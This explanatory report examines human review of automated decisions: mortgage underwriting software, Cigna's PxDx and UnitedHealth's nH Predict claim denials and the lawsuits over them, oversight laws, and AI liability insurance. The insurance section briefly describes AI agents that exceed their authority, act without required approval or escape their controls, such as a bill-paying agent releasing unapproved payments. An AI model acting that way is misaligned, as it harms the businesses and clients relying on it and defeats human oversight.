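Relying on the software is easier to defend if it predicts defaults better than people do. The best-known comparison, published in 2002 by Susan Wharton Gates, Vanessa Gail Perry and Peter Zorn, covers nearly 1,000 loans made in 1993 and 1994. Freddie Mac bought the loans from a major lender in 1995 as part of an affordable housing program. Its quality-control staff thought they fell outside its guidelines, so underwriters reviewed them all again, which took six months. The researchers later ran the loans through the 1995 and 2000 versions of Loan Prospector and tracked payments until mid-2001.

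The results below, from Foote and colleagues and from Gates and colleagues, compare delinquency among the accepted loans with the average for the whole sample. A loan counts as delinquent if the borrower fell 90 days behind.

| Who decided | Loans accepted | Delinquency of accepted loans relative to average |
|---|---|---|
| Human underwriters | 51.6% | 1.04 |
| Loan Prospector, 1995 version | 44.8% | 0.21 |
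| Loan Prospector, 2000 version | 87.4% | 0.70 |

The underwriters accepted 52% of the loans, including about 54% of those that became delinquent. The loans they rejected had 0.96 times the average delinquency rate, so they did slightly better than the loans the underwriters accepted. The 1995 software accepted somewhat fewer loans than the underwriters did, and those loans had about a fifth of the average delinquency rate. Freddie Mac used the accuracy of the 2000 version mainly to approve more people. That version accepted 87% of the loans, including about 62% of the delinquent ones.

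The comparison also suggests that underwriters free to overrule the software would have approved some of the worst loans. They would have approved about 7% of the loans despite a caution from the 2000 version, and these had 3.5 times the average delinquency rate. Loans that both the underwriters and the software doubted had about 2.6 times the average. The first group is small, though, at only about 70 loans.

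The design put the underwriters at a disadvantage. The sample included only loans that the lender's own staff had approved, so it left out the applicants they had rejected, including perhaps the most obvious bad risks. The 2000 version also had an advantage, because Freddie Mac built it after some of these borrowers had defaulted. The loans came from one lender's affordable housing program, so the result might not hold for ordinary borrowers.

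Gates and Zorn had a stake in the result because they worked for Freddie Mac, which charged lenders for using Loan Prospector and had promised a US senator in 1996 that statistical models would be more accurate than people. The loan data also came from Freddie Mac. A 1996 Federal Reserve study by Robert Avery and colleagues gives the software's approach some outside support. It found that credit scores helped to predict mortgage defaults and that debt-to-income ratios hardly did, but it did not compare the software with human underwriters.

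### Automated approval and the mortgage crisis

From 2007, falling house prices and mass defaults caused a financial crisis, and in September 2008 the federal government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Economists disagree about how much automated underwriting contributed to the crisis.

Foote and colleagues think automated underwriting contributed little to the housing boom of the 2000s. Because the new models gave less weight to debt payments, lenders could approve larger loans for people with modest incomes. If these larger loans had caused the boom, lending should have grown fastest for people with lower incomes. That happened in the 1990s, but in the 2000s new loans grew at about the same rate at every income level. Foote and colleagues conclude that both borrowers and lenders expected house prices to keep rising.

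Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compare lenders that adopted Loan Prospector early with early adopters of DU. Both groups automated their work, but at first Loan Prospector used the new statistical rules while DU applied Fannie Mae's old manual ones. The Loan Prospector group made about 10% more loans that were large relative to income, and the increase reached borrowers at all income levels. Similar growth across income levels therefore does not rule out an effect of the software. House prices rose an extra 1.8% over three years where the group's market share was one standard deviation higher.

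The local effect is fairly convincing, but its importance nationally is much less certain. The December 2025 version of the study estimated that the spread of the two systems could explain around half of the growth in house prices from 1993 to 2005, or around 20% excluding the effect of rising expectations. It assumed that later adopters affected prices as much as the first ones did. The introduction to the May 2026 version says only that the technology could have played a role in the early stages of the boom.

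Even if Johnson and Tzur-Ilan are right, their results do not show that human review would have helped. They attribute the growth in lending to the new rules, and an underwriter who applied those rules by hand would have approved the same large loans.

Just before the crisis, lenders still typically underwrote the weaker grades of subprime loans (loans to borrowers with poor credit) by hand, according to *Automated Underwriting* (2006), a post on the blog Credit Slips. Some lenders did submit such loans to the software. In testimony available from House Oversight Committee Democrats, Edward Pinto, a critic of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, quoted an internal Freddie Mac email from April 2004 warning that if lenders sent Loan Prospector only subprime loans, "it will miss some, maybe even a lot". The email shows that Freddie Mac's staff knew of the weakness, but it doesn't show how many bad loans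 were approved.

False data could defeat both human and automated review. Foote and colleagues cite research that found incomes on mortgage records overstated by around 15% to 20% in 2005 and 2006. The software may have made some deception easier. According to Gates and colleagues, by 2003 a lender paid about $20 per application and could resubmit it up to 15 times. Lenders could use resubmissions to try a smaller loan, but a dishonest lender could also use them to find out how much income the borrower needed to claim.

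The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, set up by Congress, concluded in 2011 that collapsing lending standards and the packaging of mortgages into securities had spread the crisis. The majority found that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had contributed but were not a primary cause. One dissenting member, Peter Wallison, blamed government housing policy, including the pressure on the two companies to buy riskier loans. Neither the majority nor Wallison identified automated approval as the main cause.

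The lenders' promises did not prevent the crisis either. The book chapter *Representations and Warranties* argues that they failed to stop bad loans, and that expecting them to arguably made matters worse. A promise to buy back a loan is worth only what the lender can pay, and a lender that has sold thousands of bad loans may fail when all the buyers demand their money back.

### What an underwriter could have seen

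A careful underwriter could have caught some false applications, for example by noticing that a claimed salary was implausible for the job. That would have prevented some defaults even when house prices fell.

A nationwide fall in house prices was a different kind of danger because no single loan file would have revealed it. If the $300,000 house in the earlier example lost 20% of its value, it would be worth $240,000, and the borrower would owe $24,000 more than that. A borrower who then lost a job could not repay the loan by selling the house. Other borrowers with small down payments would face the same problem, even if their applications had been honest. An underwriter who expected prices to fall could have refused them all, but another lender would probably have approved many of them.

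The people who set the rules for all lenders and had data on millions of loans were best placed to act. In 2001 Freddie Mac found that some loans on the border between prime and subprime had performed well over several years. It adjusted its underwriting software, Loan Prospector, to accept more of them, and expected the change to help about 1.5 million borrowers over the next five years. A person reviewing that change could have asked once how such loans would perform if house prices fell, while underwriters would have had to ask about each loan separately. A mistake in the new setting would have affected every lender that used the software.

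Bringing back human underwriting on a large scale would now be hard. In National Mortgage News' *Improving underwriting will mean making inclusive automated models*, a mortgage services executive says few good manual underwriters remained after the financial crisis. Many younger underwriters have only worked with automated systems. Under Fannie Mae's guide, lenders still rely on underwriters to investigate contradictions in the file and to judge borrowers the software flags as doubtful.

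## Health insurance claims: laws that require a human reviewer

Fannie Mae's waiver gives lenders a reason to leave credit decisions to software, but many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer can refuse payment on medical grounds. An insurer that automates its refusals must therefore keep doctors in the process, though it can leave them almost nothing to do.

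In this section, the insurer is the organization making automated decisions, not a company pricing someone else's risk. Its usual reason for refusing a claim is that the treatment was not "medically necessary". A doctor it employs, called a medical director, signs the refusal.

### Cigna's PxDx

Cigna insures or administers health plans for about 18 million people. In March 2023, the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna had listed certain tests and procedures with the diagnoses that justified each one. If a claim paired a procedure with a diagnosis that was not on the list, the software marked it for denial and sent it to a medical director. Former employees said medical directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said it took "all of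 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes a claim, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, enough to occupy more than 70 full-time doctors for the two months. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in that period, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed.

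Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment by automatically approving claims with the right diagnosis codes, and that because the review happens after treatment, nobody is denied care. It also denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. In *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, Hilton quotes the company as saying that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx. In court, Cigna (2025) has denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors review the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information.

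Alan Muney, the doctor who led the system's development, defended it as a cheap way to find claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. A person checking the software would probably add more errors than they removed if the only question were whether two codes match a list, but medical necessity depends on the patient, and the software had very little information about each patient. Two former Cigna doctors said the marked claims lacked even basic facts such as the patient's gender.

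A more careful review can fail too. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, though van Terheyden could hardly have documented one without a test. Cigna paid only after an independent reviewer found the test justified, seven months after it was done.

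### Why a real review didn't pay

Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal, in which a nurse and then a doctor reviewed the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars, so paying for a cheap test cost less than refusing it.

In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. Until then it had paid every claim for the test without review. Cigna estimated that the change would produce 17,800 refusals and save $2.4 million a year, or about $135 per refusal, and it added the test to the list. If a proper review had cost $200, reviewing those refusals would have cost $3.56 million, more than Cigna stood to save. Because a signature cost almost nothing, almost all of the $2.4 million was profit for whoever paid the claims.

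A rule that requires real review can therefore protect patients even if the reviewer never overturns a denial, because the cost of review discourages insurers from denying claims. It discourages them just as much from denying claims for useless tests, so it also makes insurance more expensive.

Appeals put little pressure on Cigna. It expected about 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal, which would mean 890 appeals a year for the nerve test. If Cigna lost every one, it would still keep about $2.28 million of the savings, before the cost of handling the appeals. Few of the other patients would hire a lawyer over a few hundred dollars.

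These savings and doctors' wages are enough to explain why review at Cigna became nominal, without any discount from a liability insurer. The incentive is also the reverse of the one facing a doctor who diagnoses with AI. A medical director who overrules the software immediately costs the company money, while a wrong refusal mainly harms the patient.

An error in the list could cause many wrong refusals before anyone noticed it. Suppose the list omitted a valid diagnosis and Cigna wrongly refused 10,000 claims of $300 each, so that patients lost $3 million. If 5% appealed, Cigna would receive 500 appeals, and different doctors might handle each as an isolated case. The doctors who signed the original refusals 50 at a time would be unlikely to notice the pattern.

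### The lawsuit over PxDx

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, but no court has yet decided whether Cigna's doctors reviewed claims properly. The main ruling so far is the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge mostly assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law.

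The patients' health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors approved the refusals. The judge held that the plan's plain language did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The patients also relied on an existing California statute under which only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to judge the case, may refuse care as medically unnecessary. The judge found that a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not oversee the algorithm, let alone make the decision.

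Cigna won other parts of the ruling. The judge dismissed challenges to PxDx by three of the six plaintiffs because Cigna provided a sworn statement that their claims had never gone through the system, and they had no evidence to the contrary. He also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits because, according to Cigna's summary in the scheduling report, they had not identified plan terms that required Cigna to pay.

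The surviving claims concern how Cigna made its decisions, not whether it owed the money. If the plaintiffs win on these claims, an insurer could be liable for nominal review even where a careful doctor would also have refused the claim. In the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed that the plaintiffs ask the court by October 29, 2026 to let them sue on behalf of a class of patients, and that Cigna respond in January 2027. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut.

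### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The other prominent case concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private companies provide Medicare, the federal health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over. After leaving the hospital, some patients need daily nursing or therapy in a skilled nursing facility. UnitedHealth uses its subsidiary naviHealth to decide how long to cover this care. NaviHealth's nH Predict software uses the records of similar patients to estimate, among other things, how long a patient will stay in the facility.

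Gene Lokken entered a hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle, and later received therapy in a nursing facility. UnitedHealth stopped covering his care there, and he has since died. In November 2023 his estate and another family sued in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, and other patients joined later. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used software called nH Predict instead of doctors' judgment to end coverage, and that it disciplined employees who departed from the software's estimates. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies the central allegations but admits that UnitedHealth did not cover the services Lokken received after the refusal.

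In *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group argues in its defense that naviHealth's care coordinators can approve coverage but cannot refuse it. The roughly 2,000 coordinators are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals. According to the company, if they can't tell whether care is necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who judge it individually and do not rely on the nH Predict software. The coordinators use the software to plan for a patient's discharge and to help choose the date of the next review.

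Even if all of this is true, the software could affect when coverage ends by influencing when a doctor reviews the case. Suppose it predicts a 15-day stay, so the coordinator schedules a review for day 14 instead of day 20. On day 14, a medical director using their own judgment may conclude that the patient can go home, and coverage could then end as much as six days earlier than it might have.

#### The rulings so far

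In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides the state laws behind them. He let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the court can consider whether the company kept that promise without deciding what Medicare should have covered.

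A magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents in March 2026, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. They include performance reviews and pay data for coordinators and medical directors, which may show whether employees were free to disagree with the nH Predict software. Some go back to January 2017, so the plaintiffs can compare practices before and after the software was introduced.

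The magistrate judge cited a 2024 Senate subcommittee report, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. UnitedHealth brought in a new contractor, with its own staff and procedures, at the same time, so this finding does not show that the software caused the increase.

The plaintiffs' claim for damages would put a dollar value on human review. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), they argue that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the claims review they were promised. If a court decided that $10 of each monthly premium was for that review, someone insured for three years could claim $360 without showing that a doctor would have approved the care.

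UnitedHealth replies that the "filed rate" doctrine bars this argument. The doctrine generally prevents private lawsuits from challenging prices that a company has filed with a regulator. *Minute Entry* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, recorded in September that the company could add this defense. At that point the court had not certified a class or found that nH Predict decided anyone's claim.

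Liability for breaking a promise can also encourage a company to stop making it. UnitedHealth could remove the sentence about physicians from future plan documents. Medicare's rules would still require a physician or another suitable professional to review a refusal of coverage on medical grounds, but patients would lose the basis for a suit like this one.

### What a signature is worth

Both companies kept their doctors, and the dispute is over whether those doctors decided anything. That is much harder to prove than whether a doctor was there. If an insurer had no medical director, it would break the law each time it refused a claim on medical grounds, and a patient could easily show this. But an insurer whose doctor signs without reading can still point to a licensed professional's name on every letter. Patients need internal records to prove that no real review took place. ProPublica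 relied on company documents and former employees, and the Lokken plaintiffs got their order for broad disclosure more than two years after they sued.

The law can therefore encourage insurers to obtain a reviewer's signature more reliably than it encourages careful review. A careful review costs a few hundred dollars, while a signature alone costs almost nothing, and outsiders cannot tell whether a signed decision was carefully reviewed.

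The signature may also shift blame to the person who signed. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, but what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology at the expense of the nearest person. The related term "liability sponge" is narrower and means someone whose role is to take legal responsibility, whether or not they had real control.

Cigna's medical directors fit the first description better than the second. The company sent them monthly scorecards showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases, yet the refusals carried their names, and ProPublica published three of those names. The lawsuits are against the companies. So far the doctors have received bad publicity but have not had to pay damages, and their signatures have mainly helped the companies argue that they followed the rules.

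### What the laws require of the reviewer

Legislators have responded by setting more detailed requirements for the human reviewer. California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025, and several states have passed related laws. European rules cover automated decisions more generally.

| Law | What the person must do or be able to do | How authorities check |
|---|---|---|
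| California SB 1120 (in force January 2025) | Decide after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances | Regulators can inspect the software and impose penalties |
| Texas SB 815 (September 2025) | Make the refusal without an automated system making any part of it | The insurance commissioner can audit the system at any time |
| Nebraska LB 77 (January 2026) | Provide some basis for the refusal other than an algorithm | Ordinary insurance regulation |
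| Arizona HB 2175 (July 2026) | Review each medical refusal individually, using independent medical judgment | Ordinary insurance regulation |
| GDPR, Article 22 (May 2018) | Have the authority and competence to change the decision, according to regulators' guidance | Data protection authorities and courts |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (postponed to December 2027 and August 2028) | Understand the system's limits, watch for overreliance, interpret its output, override it and stop it | Mostly the maker's own assessment, then national authorities |

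The American laws differ in how easily a company could satisfy them with a quick signature. Nebraska's is the weakest, because it only prevents an algorithm from being the sole basis for a refusal. Arizona's comes closest to describing the problem with PxDx, because it bars a medical director from relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas's is the broadest, because it bans automated systems from making a refusal "wholly or partly", though regulators will have to decide whether marking a claim for refusal counts as partly making it. None of the four laws sets a minimum review time per claim.

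These laws also leave out many patients. State law generally does not govern Medicare Advantage coverage decisions, so SB 1120 would not have helped Lokken. It also generally does not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, because ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, overrides it.

The American rules sensibly require a human reviewer for refusals but let software approve claims alone. Because the reviewer can only turn a refusal into a payment, a mistaken override may waste the insurer's money but can't deprive a patient of cover.

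#### GDPR Article 22

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorizes. When an organization relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

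The word "solely" gives organizations a reason to add a token human reviewer. European data protection authorities have said in guidance that this doesn't work, and that the reviewer must consider all the relevant data and be able to change the outcome. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023, when it found that human involvement was little more than symbolic in Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts for alleged fraud.

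That same year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. Under this approach, a court could treat the software's marking of a claim as the decision, even if a doctor signed the letter.

#### AI Act Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains that the Act splits responsibility awkwardly. The maker must enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The organization using the system must assign competent people to oversee it. But automation bias also depends on the overseers' motivation and how their work is organized, which the maker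 does not control. For example, a maker's warning about automation bias may not help reviewers whose insurer expects 50 signatures in 10 seconds.

Enforcement is also difficult because, to prove that automation bias affected a decision, an authority would need to know what an unbiased person would have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier think this will often be hard or impossible to establish. Records of who was assigned and trained are easier to check but prove little. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

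The duties for systems in listed sensitive uses, such as employment and credit, now start on December 2, 2027, and the duties for AI in already regulated products start on August 2, 2028. The list covers pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance, but does not clearly include private insurers' decisions on claims. A European version of PxDx might therefore fall outside Article 14 but still be subject to the GDPR.

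### Green's objection to human oversight rules

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 policies and argued that requiring human oversight is a mistake. He argued that people oversee algorithms poorly because they defer to wrong outputs and overrule right ones. The policies also legitimize flawed systems, because an agency can adopt a questionable algorithm and point to the human in charge instead of addressing whether it should use the algorithm at all.

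Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency to first justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public or its representatives could then reject the plan. Green wrote about governments, but the argument also fits PxDx well. Requiring a doctor's signature did not stop Cigna from using the list, and it gave the company a defense when patients complained. The same objection applies to making a physician's involvement part of the standard of care for diagnosis.

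Defenders of human review can reply that 1.2 seconds is too short for a fair test. A reviewer with enough time, the full file and no speed target might catch many errors. This is plausible, but Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that it depends on the task, so an insurer should have to show that its reviewers catch them.

Reversal rates are the obvious measure of human review, but they are easy to misread. If reviewers approve 1% of the claims marked for refusal, the software may be nearly perfect or the reviewers may not be paying attention. Appeal results are also hard to interpret. ProPublica, covering a congressional inquiry, reported that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded, so Cigna eventually reversed at least 16% of these refusals. Nobody knows how many of the others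 were wrong, since patients with stronger cases are probably more likely to appeal. These figures also don't cover PxDx, which handles claims after treatment.

A better test would include claims whose right answer is known. An insurer could ask independent doctors to identify 200 claims that it ought to pay, then put them among those marked for refusal. A medical director who approved 150 of them would be providing real review, unlike one who approved two. The insurer would also need to include some claims that it ought to refuse, or a reviewer could pass by approving everything. A regulator could run the same test, and so could a liability insurer deciding whether to cover the health insurer.

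### Have the laws changed refusals?

No published study appears to have measured whether SB 1120 or the other new state laws changed how often insurers refuse claims or reverse their refusals. Experience under older rules gives little reason to expect improvement. California already required a qualified professional to make medical refusals when Cigna's doctors were signing them in batches, and UnitedHealth's refusal rate more than doubled even though the company said only physicians could refuse care.

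Neither example shows that such rules have no effect, because refusals might have been even more common without them. A useful study would compare how refusals and successful appeals changed in California after January 2025 with how they changed in states without such a law. It would need to separate plans covered by SB 1120 from those governed only by federal law. If refusals fell only in the covered plans, the law would be the likely cause. Researchers would still have to check whether insurers had begun to review claims properly or had just stopped contesting low-cost claims.

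## Liability insurance for companies that use AI

A liability insurer could test a company's reviewers before setting the premium. Since January 2026, American insurers have also had the simpler option of adding a standard clause to the policy that excludes losses involving generative AI.

Most American businesses carry commercial general liability insurance. Its Coverage A pays for injuries to other people and damage to their property, and Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", such as libel. Businesses buy separate policies for professional mistakes (errors and omissions), for cyberattacks, and for claims against directors and officers. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that these policies long covered AI losses by default because they did not mention AI, which coverage lawyers call "silent AI". Twenty years ago, insurers found that they were covering hacking in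 the same way, so they excluded it from ordinary policies and began selling cyber insurance.

AI risks are hard to price because insurers have little loss history for them and one fault can cause many claims. In Lyons's example, a badly calibrated vision system on a production line passes an entire defective batch, and the insurer faces thousands of identical claims instead of the one it would have faced before. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, are even harder to price. They leave little record of what they did, and the same instruction can produce different behavior each time, according to Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article in the Casualty Actuarial Society's magazine.

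### What the exclusions remove

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard forms that most general liability insurers base their policies on. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces ISO's three generative AI exclusions, which insurers can choose to add to a policy.

| Form | What it removes if the loss arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
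| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under separate cover for products and completed work |

The forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system, trained on data, "with the ability to create content or responses". This includes chatbots and programs that write code or draw plans. It is less clear whether it includes a model that only produces a credit score or marks a claim for refusal. An insurer could argue that a score is a "response", and a company could answer that this reading would make the word "generative" meaningless.

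The phrase "arising out of" is also broad. *What construction companies should know*, by the insurance broker Gallagher, describes an AI-assisted drawing whose error contributes to a structural failure. Even if the builder's staff had reviewed and approved the drawing, the insurer could argue that the loss arose out of generative AI and refuse to pay.

Human review therefore makes no difference under this clause, and a company could lose its cover for a mistake in a drawing however carefully its staff had checked it. The clause does give companies a reason to do the work without generative AI, because the policy would still cover an engineer who made the same mistake unaided.

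A company that uses AI despite the exclusion pays for its own losses, so it keeps the full benefit when a reviewer prevents one. If an insured company with a credibility weight of 0.2 prevents a $100,000 loss, the insurer lowers its estimate of the company's losses by about $20,000, whereas an uninsured company saves the whole $100,000. So the exclusion could strengthen the case for review in a company that can afford its own losses and thinks ahead about them.

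Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes an "absolute" AI exclusion from the insurer W.R. Berkley for directors and officers, errors and omissions, and fiduciary liability policies. It removes cover for the use or development of AI, the company's AI policies and procedures, and its breach of any legal duty in using AI. The insurer could cite this exclusion if shareholders sued directors for dropping human review or for keeping a reviewer who did nothing.

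### How widely insurers use them

Insurers have filed many AI exclusions with state regulators, but nobody has published a count of the policies that contain one. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports a review by Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors. The review found 4,078 records of such exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia through July 31, 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force. Monthly filings peaked at 413 in February 2026.

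These records are kept by state, so an insurer that files one form everywhere creates one record in each state. If every insurer had filed in all 50 jurisdictions, the total would be only about 80 nationwide filings. An insurer with a form in force can also leave it off most of its policies. The filings therefore don't establish the claim in the headline of another article by Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, but they do show that large insurers are interested. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed the ISO forms or their own versions by April.

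The count also omits "non-admitted" insurers, which sell specialized cover without filing their forms for state approval. These insurers may exclude AI more often, so the true number could be higher.

In July, Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. A year earlier, the co-founder of Testudo, a startup that was preparing to sell AI cover and stood to gain from wide adoption, had predicted that 95% of insurers would use the forms immediately, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The market was still split in September 2026, with no clear standard (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*).

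Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that some insurers may avoid broad AI exclusions because they make a policy harder to sell when nearly every customer uses AI. Others may cover the risk for an extra premium. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

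### Policies that cover AI expressly

In November 2026 the cyber insurer Cowbell began selling separate AI liability insurance to small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents. According to *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026), the policy covers the business's own losses and claims by other people. It applies when an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval, gives out inaccurate or unsafe information, or escapes its controls.

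Two of Cowbell's examples concern missing human review. In the first, an agent that pays a company's bills misreads which ones are approved. It releases duplicate payments and payments for canceled orders without a person signing off, and the company cannot recover some of the money because a supplier has gone into liquidation. In the second, a bookkeeping agent uses old tax rates and files clients' tax returns without anyone checking them. The clients sue the bookkeeping firm over the penalties.

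Cowbell pays for such losses, which makes it less risky for a business to let agents work unsupervised. Digital Diagnostics removed a similar obstacle for clinics when it accepted liability for its retinal screening system. But Cowbell also considers how much of its agents' work a business can observe, how much autonomy the agents have, and what rules govern them. If greater autonomy raises the price enough, a business that removes human approval will pay for the extra risk. The launch announcement doesn't include the policy's limit or how autonomy affects its price.

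Larger companies can buy AI cover as part of a cyber policy. Cowbell's Prime One, for companies with annual revenue between $250 million and $1 billion, has limits of up to $10 million, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Armilla, which sells AI cover through the Lloyd's of London market, raised its limit to $25 million per occurrence, according to Insure Your Agent, an anonymous website. Bauer describes eight-figure limits for policies that appeared in 2025 and 2026, which makes the $25 million figure plausible.

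Testudo planned its policy for companies that use other firms' generative AI, such as customer service chatbots, and chose not to insure the developers. The policy's coverage was to include injury, property damage, defamation, disclosure of protected data, and financial losses from wrong outputs. Before the launch, Big I wrote that there would be no "invasive, time-consuming audits". The lack of audits should make the policy easier to sell, but Testudo would find it hard to tell whether a customer's reviewers can catch errors.

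Harbor, a San Francisco startup that raised $10 million in October, plans to monitor every AI agent a company runs, block bad actions before they happen, and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). The insurer's software would then do some of the work of a human reviewer.

### What insurers ask about human review

Insurers have begun to ask about human oversight when companies apply for cover. *The AI Insurance Application Playbook* (Sneider, 2026) reports that underwriters for four kinds of policy ask which AI tools a company uses, who governs them, how humans oversee them, and what the board is told about them. Sneider says many insurers no longer accept a company's word and want logs, screenshots and proof that it has tested its controls. Companies that can't answer may face exclusions or lower coverage limits. Sneider published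 this guide independently, and an insurer's own application form would be better evidence.

The most detailed public requirements come from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that aims to provide insurance, audits and certification for AI agents, according to Fortune (2025). Its standard, AIUC-1, covers agents' security, safety and reliability. AIUC explained part of it in comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

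AIUC's *Response to Consultation* uses the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorized refund. To show that it controls this risk, a company provides the settings that restrict which tools the agent may use, the limits on its transactions, and records of its actions. A tester then tries to make the agent break the rules. Human approval of sensitive actions is a "supplemental control", which the company may omit. For actions with serious consequences in general, AIUC lets the company choose from human approval, value limits, automated monitoring and escalation to a person, according to the risk. It does expect staff to be able to pause or restrict an agent, and wants companies to test whether this works.

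Under an earlier version of the standard, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Flag high risk outputs*, a company could meet a requirement about human review with little review. The control, which is optional, calls for an alert that flags high-risk outputs for a person to check. Its core evidence is a written definition of "high-risk" and proof that software detects such outputs. Evidence of what the reviewers do is only supplemental, and might include a list of assigned reviewers, a queue with target response times, and rules for recording decisions. None of these would show whether the reviewers catch errors, and a target response time could encourage them to hurry, as Cigna's scorecards did.

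An insurer can test a limit on refunds or share orders more easily than it can test a reviewer's skill. It may therefore give more credit for limits and logs, even if it values human judgment. To get that credit, a company could replace its reviewers with automatic controls, although the insurer never asked it to remove anyone.

It is still unclear whether any insurer charges less for keeping a reviewer, or for removing one. Insure Your Agent claims that businesses with human oversight logs, written policies and incident procedures get "materially better" terms. Even if this is true, it doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to the reviewers and how much to the paperwork. A log of rubber-stamped approvals might earn the same terms.

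### How more claims data could change the price

The extra charge for uncertainty, which can favor human review at first, should shrink as insurers collect data on unsupervised AI. They could then come to charge less for it than for reviewed work. Suppose an insurer expects a company's AI to cause $100,000 of claims a year with human review and $80,000 without, because the reviewers wrongly overrule it too often. The insurer has long experience with reviewed work and adds 20% for uncertainty. For unsupervised work it adds 100% at first and 20% once it has several years of claims. Leaving out other costs, the premiums would be:

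| | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| Premium with little data on unsupervised work | $120,000 | $160,000 |
| Premium after several years | $120,000 | $96,000 |

In this invented example, the company at first saves $40,000 a year on its premium by keeping its reviewers. Later it would save $24,000 by dropping them, even though neither the software nor the reviewers have changed. This reversal depends on the assumption that review adds to claims. If reviewers prevented more losses than they caused, better data would reduce the discount for keeping them but not turn it into a penalty.

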